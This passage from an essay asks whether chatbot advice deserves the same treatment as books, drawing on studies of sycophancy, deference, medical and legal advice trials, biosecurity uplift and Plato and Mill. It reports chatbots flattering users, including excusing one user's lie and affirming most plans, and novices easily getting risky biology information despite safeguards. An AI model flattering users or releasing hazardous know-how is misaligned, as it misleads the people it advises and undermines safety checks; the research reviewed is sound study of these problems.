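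One simple remedy is to ask a question instead of stating a view. *Ask Don't Tell*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), used 40 questions on debatable topics and reworded each as ten statements of varying certainty. For example, "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" became a flat assertion, a belief and a conviction. Three models showed almost no sycophancy in response to the questions, but their sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher for the statements. Sycophancy also rose with the user's certainty, and "I believe" produced more of it than "the user believes".

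The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary reports that telling a model to turn a user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Having a separate model rewrite the statement first worked better still. Users can do this themselves by asking "Is this a shiitake?" instead of saying that it is. The summary cautions that the experiment used single exchanges on topics without a clear right answer, so the remedy still needs testing on questions about mushrooms and medicines.

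Rephrasing probably won't be enough for personal conflicts. Jain and colleagues' scenarios already ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and models without any history still failed to suggest any fault in 30% to 73% of replies. A person's account of a quarrel favours their own side well before the final question. Cheng's team found that a model is more critical when it is made to begin its reply with "wait a minute". Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points for agreement during training, but this penalty would have to avoid teaching the model to contradict people who are right.

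### Readers who choose to be flattered

Defenders of parity can reply that people already choose books and podcasts that flatter them. With so many podcasts available, someone can find a host who endorses almost any belief. If they search until they find one, the host's agreement is no better evidence for the belief than a sycophantic chatbot's. In the experiments on political attitudes, people also consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to those that challenged them.

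But a reader who looks for a book that agrees with them can know that they chose it for that reason, and most subscribers to a partisan podcast know which side it is on. A chatbot's user may have wanted an outside opinion, and doesn't see the training that tilted the answer. The same participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people described the two kinds of chatbot as objective equally often.

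A book can also flatter a type of person, but not a particular reader. It might encourage readers to put their own needs first, but each reader must still decide whether that excuses what they did. Stanford University describes a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". A self-help author could not have excused that particular lie, because the author would not have known about it.

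Some published sources also change to suit their audience. A podcaster who watches the download figures may drift towards what listeners like, but this takes months and happens in public, where a critic can compare this year's episodes with last year's. A recommendation system is closer to a chatbot because it selects different videos for different people, but it can't rewrite a video to agree with the viewer.

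When a chatbot changes its answer to suit the user, the developer's training explains much of the match, whereas readers who find their prejudices confirmed in a flattering book chose that book themselves. The developer can also test for the problem by asking the chatbot the same question from both sides. This is a good reason to hold developers responsible for errors that appear only when the user already believes them. It doesn't apply to a chatbot that calls a death cap edible whatever the forager thinks, because a bad field guide can make the same kind of mistake.

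## Why people believe and act on chatbot advice

A forager with no idea what he has picked may eat it just because a chatbot calls it edible. He takes the chatbot's word, as he might take a doctor's, without being argued out of a doubt or having a guess confirmed. Philosophers call this deference. It often rests on perceived authority, which is how expert and trustworthy the recipient thinks a source is, whether or not it is.

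It can be reasonable to defer to a source, as most people do when they believe what physicists tell them about atoms without checking. But people who defer depend on the source being reliable, because they give up the chance to weigh its reasons and notice bad ones.

### What makes a chatbot seem like an authority

Fluent writing probably makes people more likely to believe chatbot advice. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) gave people medical answers written by doctors and by GPT-3, an early language model. Readers said they understood the AI's answers better (about 4.5 out of 5, against 4.0 for the doctors'), although the two sets of answers did not differ significantly in length or on a standard readability formula.

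Appearing confident and neutral may also make chatbots more persuasive. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that models often sound surer than their accuracy warrants, and earlier findings that people tend to regard a machine's output as more objective than equivalent human work. The evidence that human-like warmth persuades people is weaker. Praise and emojis made the flood-defence assistant less persuasive, and a warm tone made no difference in the experiments on quarrels.

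Chatbots may also gain authority by answering easy questions well. Someone who has had a hundred good recipes from a chatbot may trust it about which mushrooms are safe to put in them, though skill with recipes is weak evidence of skill with mushrooms. Familiarity alone may also give a chatbot authority. In the five-day experiment on relationship advice, users came to see the chatbot as more competent, but Akbulut and colleagues found no change in how appropriate users considered its responses. By the end, users felt more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or a subject-matter expert.

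### Following a recommendation without reasons

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) ran three experiments to try to distinguish deferring to advice from being persuaded by the reasons for it. They used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop online for $300 after promising it to an uncle for $200.

In one experiment, 663 people in the UK answered a dilemma before and after using a chatbot that recommended the selfish option. The chatbot gave one group sensible reasons, another only a restatement of the facts, and a third absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at the lower price. Without reasons, the recommendation moved people about 7 points towards selfishness on a 100-point scale, and adding sensible reasons made no significant difference. The absurd reasons moved people about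 7 points the other way.

People do have some discernment, but they seem to judge each answer separately. In another of the experiments, with 490 people, half first received useless advice from a chatbot. It told one person whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work to try daily interpretive dance. People rated this chatbot far lower than one that had given good advice, yet its later, sensible-sounding recommendation influenced them just as much. This counts against the idea that people follow advice because of the adviser's good record, at least on moral questions.

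Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether an answer "seems good enough" and then defer to it. This check catches absurd claims, such as that laptops are sentient, but it would miss a death cap mushroom identified as an edible species, because the wrong answer reads just like a right one. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, which may weaken the check further.

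All of this happens with human advisers too. *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, also found that they accepted moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons, whether they thought the adviser was a chatbot or a human. Those who think chatbot advice should be treated like published advice can fairly say that readers of advice columns may be just as uncritical.

### The UK advice trial

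The participants had nothing at stake in moral dilemmas about somebody else's laptop. The best evidence on advice about people's own problems comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK adults. Each participant chose one topic from health, careers or relationships and answered questions about it. Most then discussed a problem of their own with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a randomly chosen control group talked to it about a hobby or interest.

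The researchers also randomly varied the chatbot's instructions. Some versions had extra safety guidance, some had to give concrete steps, and some received the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported whether they had followed the advice.

| Group | Said they had followed the advice |
|---|---|
| Talked about a hobby (control) | 59.5% |
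| Talked about a personal problem | 75.6% |
| – chatbot without personal information | 73.6% |
| – chatbot with personal information | 77.7% |
| – most severe problems | 62% |

Of the three variations, only personal information reliably made a difference, adding four percentage points. The advice groups differed from the control group by 16 points, or 27% in relative terms.

People with the most severe problems were the least likely to follow the advice, but most still did. The rate also stayed above 60% when the advice had serious consequences or would be hard to undo. Luettgau and colleagues worry that people don't become more careful as the stakes rise. The worry is reasonable, but the trial didn't measure whether people relied on the advice too much. An automatic filter, trained on ratings by professionals such as clinicians and career coaches, replaced any reply it flagged as harmful.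 A later manual check found that only 0.09% of the chatbot's replies were potentially harmful, and that these would have reached 22 participants without the filter. If the advice was mostly sound, people with serious problems had good reason to follow it.

The advice did not make people feel better for long. Immediately afterwards, those who had discussed a problem had lower well-being than those who had discussed a hobby, but by the follow-up there was no difference. People whose chatbot had their personal information ended up slightly better off than those whose chatbot didn't, but no better off than the control group. Whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby, participants who followed the advice reported greater improvement than those who didn't, possibly because they were more motivated to begin with.

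This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes chatbots will improve people's mood, but mood is a poor test of whether the advice was good. Advice to have a lump examined could save someone's life without making them happier within three weeks.

All the figures for following advice are self-reported. Someone who went for one walk could truthfully say they had followed advice to exercise, and someone who did nothing might say so to please the researchers. The control group's 59.5% suggests that participants counted small efforts as following advice. Comparing the groups removes only some of this bias, because the chatbot gave people with problems more suggestions, and so more chances to follow one.

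The trial also had no group that read an article on the same problem. If 70% of readers had followed a good article about sleeping badly, conversation would have added little to what print can do. If only 40% had, the result would be strong evidence against parity. The 75.6% figure shows that chatbots influence what people do, or at least what they say they do, but not that they influence people more than a book does.

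### Good and bad answers in medicine and law

Following advice is dangerous when people can't tell that it is wrong. Shekar and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients, and asked four physicians to judge its answers. Based on the physicians' combined ratings, 44% of GPT-3's answers fell into a low-accuracy group. Members of the public then read a selection of the doctors' and GPT-3's answers without knowing who had written each one.

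Participants judged 95% of the accurate AI answers to be valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors'. They accepted most of the low-accuracy AI advice, but the experiment doesn't show that people prefer it to a doctor's, because the difference between the last two figures was not significant. When another group guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, they were right about half the time, as expected by chance.

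GPT-3 is out of date, and newer models make fewer mistakes of the kind the physicians marked down. But mistakes don't become easier for readers to spot when they are less frequent, and if anything, rare ones are harder to watch for.

The evidence on legal advice is similar. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared answers from GPT-4o and from lawyers to 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law. People who didn't know the source were more confident about acting on the AI's advice (7.23 on a scale from 1 to 9) than on the lawyers' (6.74). A second group of 78 people showed the same preference, by a smaller margin. When labels revealed the source, the ratings were 7.42 for the AI and 7.30 for the lawyers, and the difference was no longer significant. The labels seem to have raised people's confidence in the lawyers' advice without lowering their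 confidence in the AI's.

Schneiders and colleagues did not grade the answers for accuracy, but one pair suggests why people might prefer a worse answer. The question concerned a ticket issued under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o accepted that name and explained what the section prohibits. The lawyer wrote "I presume" and identified a different statute, the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. A layperson could easily mistake the lawyer's care for uncertainty and assume GPT-4o knew the law because it accepted the name in the question.

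Preferring AI advice isn't always a mistake. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, compared replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline. They ranked the replies of GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human ones, without knowing the sources. They were judging how effective the advice looked, but nobody tried it out.

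Checking every fact in a piece of advice won't reveal some of its faults. NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough* gives the example of someone whose abusive partner has access to their phone or accounts. Following correct advice about changing the security settings could alert the partner and provoke retaliation. A book can contain the same advice, but a chatbot could first ask who else has access.

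Expertise only partly protects people against bad AI advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with an AI's help. When the AI was right and they had been wrong, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source it cited supported that answer, and 34% of the time otherwise. When the AI was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer only 35% of the time if they thought a source supported the AI, and 92% of the time otherwise. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing. Even so, a citation seems to make both good and bad advice easier to accept.

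Trust has the same double effect on ordinary users. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more gave more correct answers when the chatbot was right and fewer when it was wrong.

### A trusted adviser who changed nothing

People don't always act on advice from a source they see as authoritative. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The experimenters promised to carry out the winner's decision, so the choice involved real money.

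People rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, and its advice as more convincing. The AI also wrote more, with an average of 525 words per conversation compared with 65 for the humans. Yet people donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

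One explanation is that the human and AI advisers gave much the same advice. Among those that named an amount, both kinds suggested about £36 on average. When Maier and colleagues put the decision directly to GPT-5.5, with no user, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, its advice was closer to what people were already inclined to do, and it affirmed the user's plan in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for the human advisers. An adviser that seldom challenges a user's decision may have little effect on it, even if the adviser seems very authoritative.

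The human advisers were other members of the public with no special knowledge, so the experiment can't show how GPT-5.5 would compare with a professional. It also didn't test a question with a right answer, where people may have more reason to defer.

### Confident wording and disclaimers

Trust is well calibrated when people rely on answers in proportion to how likely those answers are to be right. A chatbot could help by expressing doubt when it is likely to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which telling people about an AI's uncertainty brought their trust closer to its accuracy and reduced overreliance. This works only if the chatbot's stated doubt matches its real risk of error, because adding "probably" to every answer doesn't help people tell which answers to trust.

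Asking a chatbot to explain itself is a less reliable remedy. Zhou and colleagues review several experiments in which explanations made people rely on an AI more without making them better at telling its correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

General disclaimers have a different weakness in that they apply equally to every answer. Zhou's team showed 500 US adults the same five health conversations with a chatbot. For 116 of them, the only warning was a line at the bottom of the screen reading "AI can make mistakes". The other 384 first went through a series of cards describing particular risks, with examples. The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and cards about health risks lowered it more than general ones did. But people felt no more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot for health questions (3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, which could be due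 to chance).

Lower trust is an improvement only if people become warier of wrong answers than of right ones. The experiment couldn't test this because it measured attitudes, not whether participants accepted or rejected advice. Every group also saw a warning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the familiar one-line disclaimer has any effect. Zhou's team cites other experiments which found that disclaimers that stay on the screen can reduce overreliance, though the effect varies by task and user.

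The UK trial gives reason to doubt that a general warning is enough. The researchers told all participants that the advice came from an AI and should be treated with caution, yet three-quarters of those who discussed a problem said they had followed it. More might have followed it without the warning. A disclaimer may also matter in court, whether or not it changes what people do.

### What people say they trust

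In surveys, Americans sound much more sceptical than the participants in these experiments. Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 adults, in which 85% said they get health information at least sometimes from doctors and other providers, 60% from major health websites, 36% from social media and 22% from AI chatbots. Respondents rated providers highest for quality. Most people who use chatbots or social media for health information did not rate that information as highly accurate, although many found chatbots very easy to understand.

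People trust health information from influencers even less. PhillyVoice's *Half of American adults get health info from social media influencers* (2026) reports that about half of US adults get health information from influencers and podcasts, but only one in ten of them trust most of it. In another poll, about a third of people who had recently used AI for health information trusted its accuracy strongly or somewhat, according to The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026). The two questions are too different to rank chatbots against influencers precisely, and trusting "most" of what many influencers recommend is a stricter test than "somewhat" trusting one chatbot. Pew's list of seven health sources did not include books, so it can't show whether readers trust a printed guide more than a chatbot.

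People can distrust chatbots in general and still act on a particular answer, and the moral advice experiments suggest why. Participants judged each recommendation by how it looked, not by what they thought of its source. Surveys measure what people think of the source, but someone reading a chatbot's answer is judging a clear, relevant paragraph about their own problem.

### Can adults weigh what they are told?

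The parity argument assumes that adults can weigh what they read, but many adults doubt that they can. Pew Research Center reports that half of Americans find it at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information is accurate, a figure that covers information from all kinds of sources. In an earlier KFF poll, 56% were not confident that they could tell whether information from a chatbot is true or false.

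The experiments mostly support them. People reject nonsense but accept plausible mistakes. These results aren't yet a reason to treat chatbots more strictly than books, because participants in the medical and legal experiments read a single fixed answer and couldn't reply to it.

A book gives readers more evidence of its reliability than a chatbot does. A field guide has a named author, a date, a publisher with a reputation and perhaps some reviews. Its title also shows what it covers, so a forager in Japan can tell that a guide to the mushrooms of Britain may not apply there, whereas a chatbot will usually attempt an answer about either country in the same confident tone. These cues describe the book as a whole, though, and don't show which page contains an error. They have also become easier to fake, as the chatbot-written foraging guides on Amazon show.

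A chatbot lets users check its advice in ways a book can't. A forager can ask which poisonous species look similar, what feature would rule them out, and whether his photo shows it. He can also ask the same question in a new chat, and if the two answers name different species, at least one is wrong. But these checks help only someone who already has doubts, and matching answers don't prove that either is right, because a model can repeat a mistake.

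A chatbot developer can better warn people when specific advice may be unreliable than a publisher can. A warning at the front of a mushroom guide applies equally to the easiest species to identify and the deadliest. But a developer can measure how often its model misidentifies each species from a photo, and have the chatbot refuse to call a mushroom edible where the error rate is high.

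## Does a conversation do more harm or good than looking it up?

A chatbot that refuses to identify a mushroom protects the forager only if he then does something safer. He might wait for an expert, or he might search the web, find a photo that looks similar and eat the mushroom. This comparison is the starting point for one version of the parity argument, according to which a chatbot makes nobody worse off because whatever it tells people is already in the library.

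Whether a chatbot adds harm depends on what people would have done without it. The added harm is how much more harm comes to people who have a chatbot than to similar people who have only their ordinary sources, such as search engines, books, friends and guesswork. It is negative if the chatbot prevents more harm than it causes.

A fact in a library may affect no one, because someone has to know which book to look in, find the page and apply the fact to their own problem. A chatbot that does this work can change what happens even if every fact it supplies is already in the library.

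Added harm is the right measure for a government that wants to know whether chatbots make people safer overall, but it doesn't settle whether one injured person has a fair complaint. For example, a doctor who misreads an X-ray is still to blame even if the patient would otherwise have gone to a worse doctor.

### More accurate answers, more poisonings

Suppose 5,000 people find wild mushrooms they would like to eat. Before chatbots, 1,000 of them use a field guide, and 4% of those wrongly conclude that a poisonous mushroom is edible. Once a chatbot is available, all 5,000 ask it, and it makes the same mistake 2% of the time. Suppose also that everyone who wrongly believes a mushroom is edible eats it.

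| What people do | Poisoned after a wrong answer | Poisoned after a guess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 use the guide and 4,000 leave the mushrooms alone | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1,000 use the guide and 4,000 guess, 10% of them wrongly | 40 | 400 | 440 |
| All 5,000 ask the chatbot | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The chatbot makes half as many mistakes per answer as the guide, but it also reaches 4,000 people who would not have opened a guide. If they would have left their mushrooms in the wood, the chatbot adds 60 poisonings. If they would have guessed which ones were safe, it prevents 340. A developer could truthfully advertise the low error rate while a poison centre truthfully reports more victims. Neither figure measures the added harm, which depends on what those 4,000 people would have done without the chatbot.

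### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) directly compared chatbots with people's usual sources of health advice. Researchers gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios that doctors had written, and randomly assigned them to consult either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant.

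The models did better alone than people did when using them. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. It was also better at identifying the more serious possibilities.

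The transcripts show that information got lost both before it reached the models and after they replied. In 16 of the 30 chats that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something the model needed, and only seven of those users supplied more later. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all chats, but many users left it out of their final answer. On average, a model suggested about two conditions per chat, of which 34% were right. The conditions users listed in their final answers were right 39% of the time, so users were barely better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

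The supposed advantage of conversation over print is that users can supply missing facts. Here that did little good, because users didn't know which facts mattered and the models often failed to ask for them the way a doctor learns to.

The scenarios were imaginary and mostly concerned common conditions, and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but think it unclear whether people using them will get better results. Developers can't easily find out by having a second model play the patient. When the researchers tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results hardly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult.

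### A chatbot before the appointment

In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues followed real patients at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, for a month in 2025. Patients who booked online with participating doctors had a 50% chance of receiving a link to a medical chatbot, usually about a day before the visit. The analysis covers 11,666 visits. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it.

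Even so, offering patients the chatbot changed their treatment. The share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and the share that included a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from 23%. Among patients who used the chatbot, the prescription share fell by an estimated 27 points and the testing share rose by an estimated 16.

Doctors in China often overprescribe, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but others may have been for medicines that patients needed. Total spending didn't change. Patients offered the chatbot were slightly less likely to come back within two weeks, although that difference was only marginally significant. In a survey, they also reported being less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, but only 13% of patients answered, so those two results are uncertain. The doctors thought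 that patients who had used AI described their symptoms more clearly.

The chatbot was more cautious about antibiotics than about tests. It attached a warning 87.6% of the time when it discussed antibiotics, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of lawsuits, since a developer might be held responsible for a harmful drug recommendation, while patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. This motive is their inference, but OpenAI's published guidelines at the time listed protection from legal harm among their aims.

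If they are right, this affects the parity argument's fourth premise, that liability would suppress useful information, because fear of liability may bias advice as well as suppress it. It also weakens the comparison between a chatbot and a book. A thousand health books err in different directions, and some of their effects cancel out, but one widely used model can nudge millions of patients the same way.

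### Finding out and remembering

Chatbots and search engines seem about equally good for answering factual questions about politics. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 people in the UK researched issues such as immigration and climate change with one or the other. Both groups came to believe true statements slightly more and false ones slightly less, and the chatbot users finished 6% to 10% sooner.

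The estimated difference in learning between the groups was 0.02, compared with 0.26 for the effect of researching a topic at all. But the plausible range for that difference, −0.09 to 0.13, was wider than the ±0.05 the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The experiment therefore can't rule out a small advantage for either group. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* adds that the sessions were short and covered one country and a handful of models.

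In a separate experiment, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to support the user's existing views or to argue for a side picked at random. People learned about as much as they did from the ordinary version. This is surprising, given how much persuasive models shifted opinions in other British experiments. Perhaps people checking particular claims are harder to mislead than people taking part in a debate.

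Ash, Galletta and Opocher's *BallotBot* comes closest to testing the same material in two formats. Around California's November 2024 referendums, some voters used a digital voter guide, and others used a chatbot with access to information from the official guide. The chatbot improved its users' answers to in-depth questions, presumably because it found and explained the relevant passage, and this counts in favour of conversation over print.

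The benefit of AI help may not outlast the conversation. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on arithmetic and reading with 1,222 people. About ten minutes of AI help improved people's work while they had it, but afterwards they did worse and gave up more often than a control group that had no AI. Without a comparison to other kinds of help, the experiments can't show whether a search engine or the answers at the back of a textbook would have had the same effect.

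Results like these depend heavily on how people use AI. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, Deming (2026) describes reading more than 75 studies of AI in education. The few good ones available in January 2026 clearly showed that unguided use harmed learning, but the fuller collection gave him "some cause for optimism". One recent experiment did compare AI with internet search. In *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, Downes (2026) reports that English sixth-formers attempted hard maths questions with a human tutor, an AI tutor or the internet, and reported an easier time with the human tutor.

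This matters little for a sprained ankle, because the person needs the answer only once. But the forager goes out again next autumn. If he used a guide, he may by then know to look for a ring and a cup, whereas if he only sent photos to a chatbot, he is still exposed to its mistakes.

### When the right answer is the dangerous one

Some users want to hurt people, and accurate advice helps them do it. The claim that everything is already in the library has been most influential in these cases, and early experiments supported it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two. OpenAI tested 100 people on planning a biological threat and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams made with and without a language model.

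Two trials published in February 2026 had more complicated results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks modelled on a dangerous procedure. Four of the 77 with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet. However, the AI group tended to get further before failing. In a pooled estimate, their success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any chatbot.

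The other trial used tasks that people could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. As in the Oxford trial, the models often did better alone than when people used them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting risky information despite the models' safeguards.

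One explanation for the gap between the trials is that laboratory work takes manual skill, which text cannot supply. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that this is only part of the explanation. They used the transcripts and notebooks from the laboratory trial to re-examine a planning step that came before any practical work, and found that the models had often given bad advice. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with getting part of that step right, but only 29 had gone on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

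Models released in 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, and they cope better with badly worded questions. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore think future trials could find a larger effect. The Oxford trial is a reason not to assume they will, because users can fail to get the right answer even when the model has it. But the UK AI Security Institute has already found larger effects than the early experiments did. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for one hazardous procedure as those with the internet alone.

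Developers have started to treat the risk as real. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, a public version that blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity and an unblocked version for a few trusted partners. R&D World reports that Anthropic thinks a later public version could lower the barriers to making biological or chemical weapons for someone with basic technical training. Blocking also stops some harmless questions, though Anthropic says its updated safeguards interrupt those about elementary biology 85% less often than the earlier ones did.

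Google's results now include AI summaries, and Zhang's team had to keep their control group away from them. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a rival model, Kimi K3, as its baseline instead of the internet. In a small trial, the company's new model helped novices less than Kimi K3 did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

That is a sensible way to decide whether releasing one more model makes things worse, but a poor way to judge chatbots as a whole. If ten successive models each made a novice 10% more likely to succeed, every developer could say that its own model had added little, yet the novice's chance of success would have grown to 2.6 times its original level.

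### Rare harms in private conversations

Even if none of 1,000 people in a trial comes to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about three in a thousand. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. If its answers seriously injured one in 100,000 of them, 2,300 people would be injured each week, but a trial the size of Oxford's would almost certainly record no such injuries.

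In the Oxford transcripts, two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. A model told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. The results count these as one wrong answer and one right one, so an average hides the inconsistency. With a medical handbook, both users would have read the same page, and anyone could have checked whether that page was safe.

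Rates from ordinary use would help, but they are easy to misread. In the UK advice trial, 0.09% of GPT-4o's replies were potentially harmful. If each of those 230 million people received one reply a week, the same rate would produce about 207,000 potentially harmful replies a week. Most would probably hurt nobody, since people ignore some bad advice and often come to no harm when they follow it. Likewise, a count of conversations that mention suicide would show how many people in distress use a chatbot, but not whether it made them better or worse. To find that out, researchers would need to know what happened to those people afterwards, and to similar people who never used a chatbot.

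Few outsiders can check private chats the way reviewers check a field guide. The bad advice in the laboratory trial was discovered because the researchers had kept every transcript, and even then a second team had to work out how much harm the advice had done.

Testing a chatbot from outside is also unreliable, because its answers change. CyberScoop reports that during a study of AI answers about elections, Google switched from written summaries to plain links for election searches in private browsing mode. It also warns that answers may vary with each user's chat history, so even a thorough test may not show what another voter was told.

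Developers do have one advantage over publishers, which is that they can correct a mistake for every user at once, while a bad mushroom guide may sit on a shelf for thirty years. But somebody has to find the mistake first, and the company that is best placed to find it also has the most to lose from publicising it.

### People with nowhere else to ask

Rare rescues are hard to detect for the same reasons as rare harms. If the bleeding had been real, the chatbot might have saved the life of the user who was sent to hospital. People saved this way have no reason to sue and seldom make the news, so court cases and press reports overrepresent harms.

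The benefits should be greatest where other sources of advice are worst. Everyone in the Oxford control group could consult the National Health Service's website. Patients at the Sichuan hospital, 44% of them farmers, had no family doctor and saw a specialist for about nine minutes. Some of the extra tests there may have caught an illness early, though the trial didn't measure this. Younger patients, men and people with jobs were most likely to use the chatbot, so free access doesn't guarantee that help reaches those who need it most.

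The cost of advice matters as much as distance. Much of what people ask chatbots about politics is practical. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that looking up information, writing and working through documents made up 89.5% of users' political messages, and that many of these messages involved the paperwork that public programmes impose. For someone who can't afford an adviser, the alternative to the chatbot is dealing with a form they don't understand.

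Chen and colleagues also cite research by Shah and Levy, who found that generative AI has substantially increased the number of people representing themselves in US federal civil courts. This is good if those people would otherwise have abandoned a sound claim, but bad if they would have hired a lawyer or if a chatbot talked them into a hopeless case. A count of court filings doesn't show how many people fall into each group.

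The alternatives to a chatbot vary most for someone in a crisis, who might otherwise have rung a helpline, talked to a friend or been alone. A patient conversation that persuades them to ring a helpline clearly helps if they would otherwise have been alone. The same conversation could do harm if it kept them from a friend who would have come round. In the replayed chats from people who had experienced delusions, models often failed to discourage self-harm, but the researchers could not know how those users would have fared without a chatbot.

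Researchers could study this by varying how early a chatbot offers to connect people in danger with a human, then checking how many accept and how they are a month later. It would be wrong to withhold help from them for the sake of a study.

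## What an adviser owes that an author does not

A user can fairly complain about a chatbot's bad advice even if chatbots prevent more harm than they cause. That complaint is fairer than a reader's complaint against an author only if advising a person carries obligations that publishing does not.

The idea that advising someone differs from publishing is very old. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (1914 translation), Socrates compares written words to figures in a painting, which look alive but stay silent when someone questions them. A reader who asks a book what it means gets the same words again. Its author can't choose who reads it, so it also reaches people who will misunderstand it. Socrates prefers the speech of someone who knows the subject, which "knows to whom it should speak, and before whom to be silent".

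A chatbot can answer questions and turn some people away, so neither of Socrates' complaints about writing applies to it. But he was praising conversation with a person who knows, and a source can reply without being knowledgeable. A chatbot that has misidentified a mushroom can also defend its mistake, which a field guide can't.

The dialogue also contains an early version of the opposite view. When Phaedrus accuses Socrates of making up a story about Egypt, Socrates replies that people were once content to listen to "an oak or a rock", provided it spoke the truth, whereas Phaedrus seems to care who is speaking. If truth is all that matters, a false sentence is as bad in a book as in a chat. That is a good standard for people who can check whether a statement is true. The forager can't, so he has to consider who is telling him and what they know about his mushroom.

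John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that newspapers should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish someone who delivers it to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house, whether in a speech or on a placard. The important difference is that the person addressing the crowd can see who is there and what they are about to do. Chatbot users often type the same kind of information, as when a forager mentions that the mushrooms are already in the pan.

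Mill's corn dealer example doesn't transfer directly to advice, because the crowd threatens someone else, whereas a forager who follows bad advice hurts himself. Mill thought adults should be free to act on their opinions at their own risk. But a forager who eats a death cap because he was told it was a shiitake hasn't chosen that risk, so respect for his freedom is no reason to excuse whoever misinformed him.

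### The case for a difference

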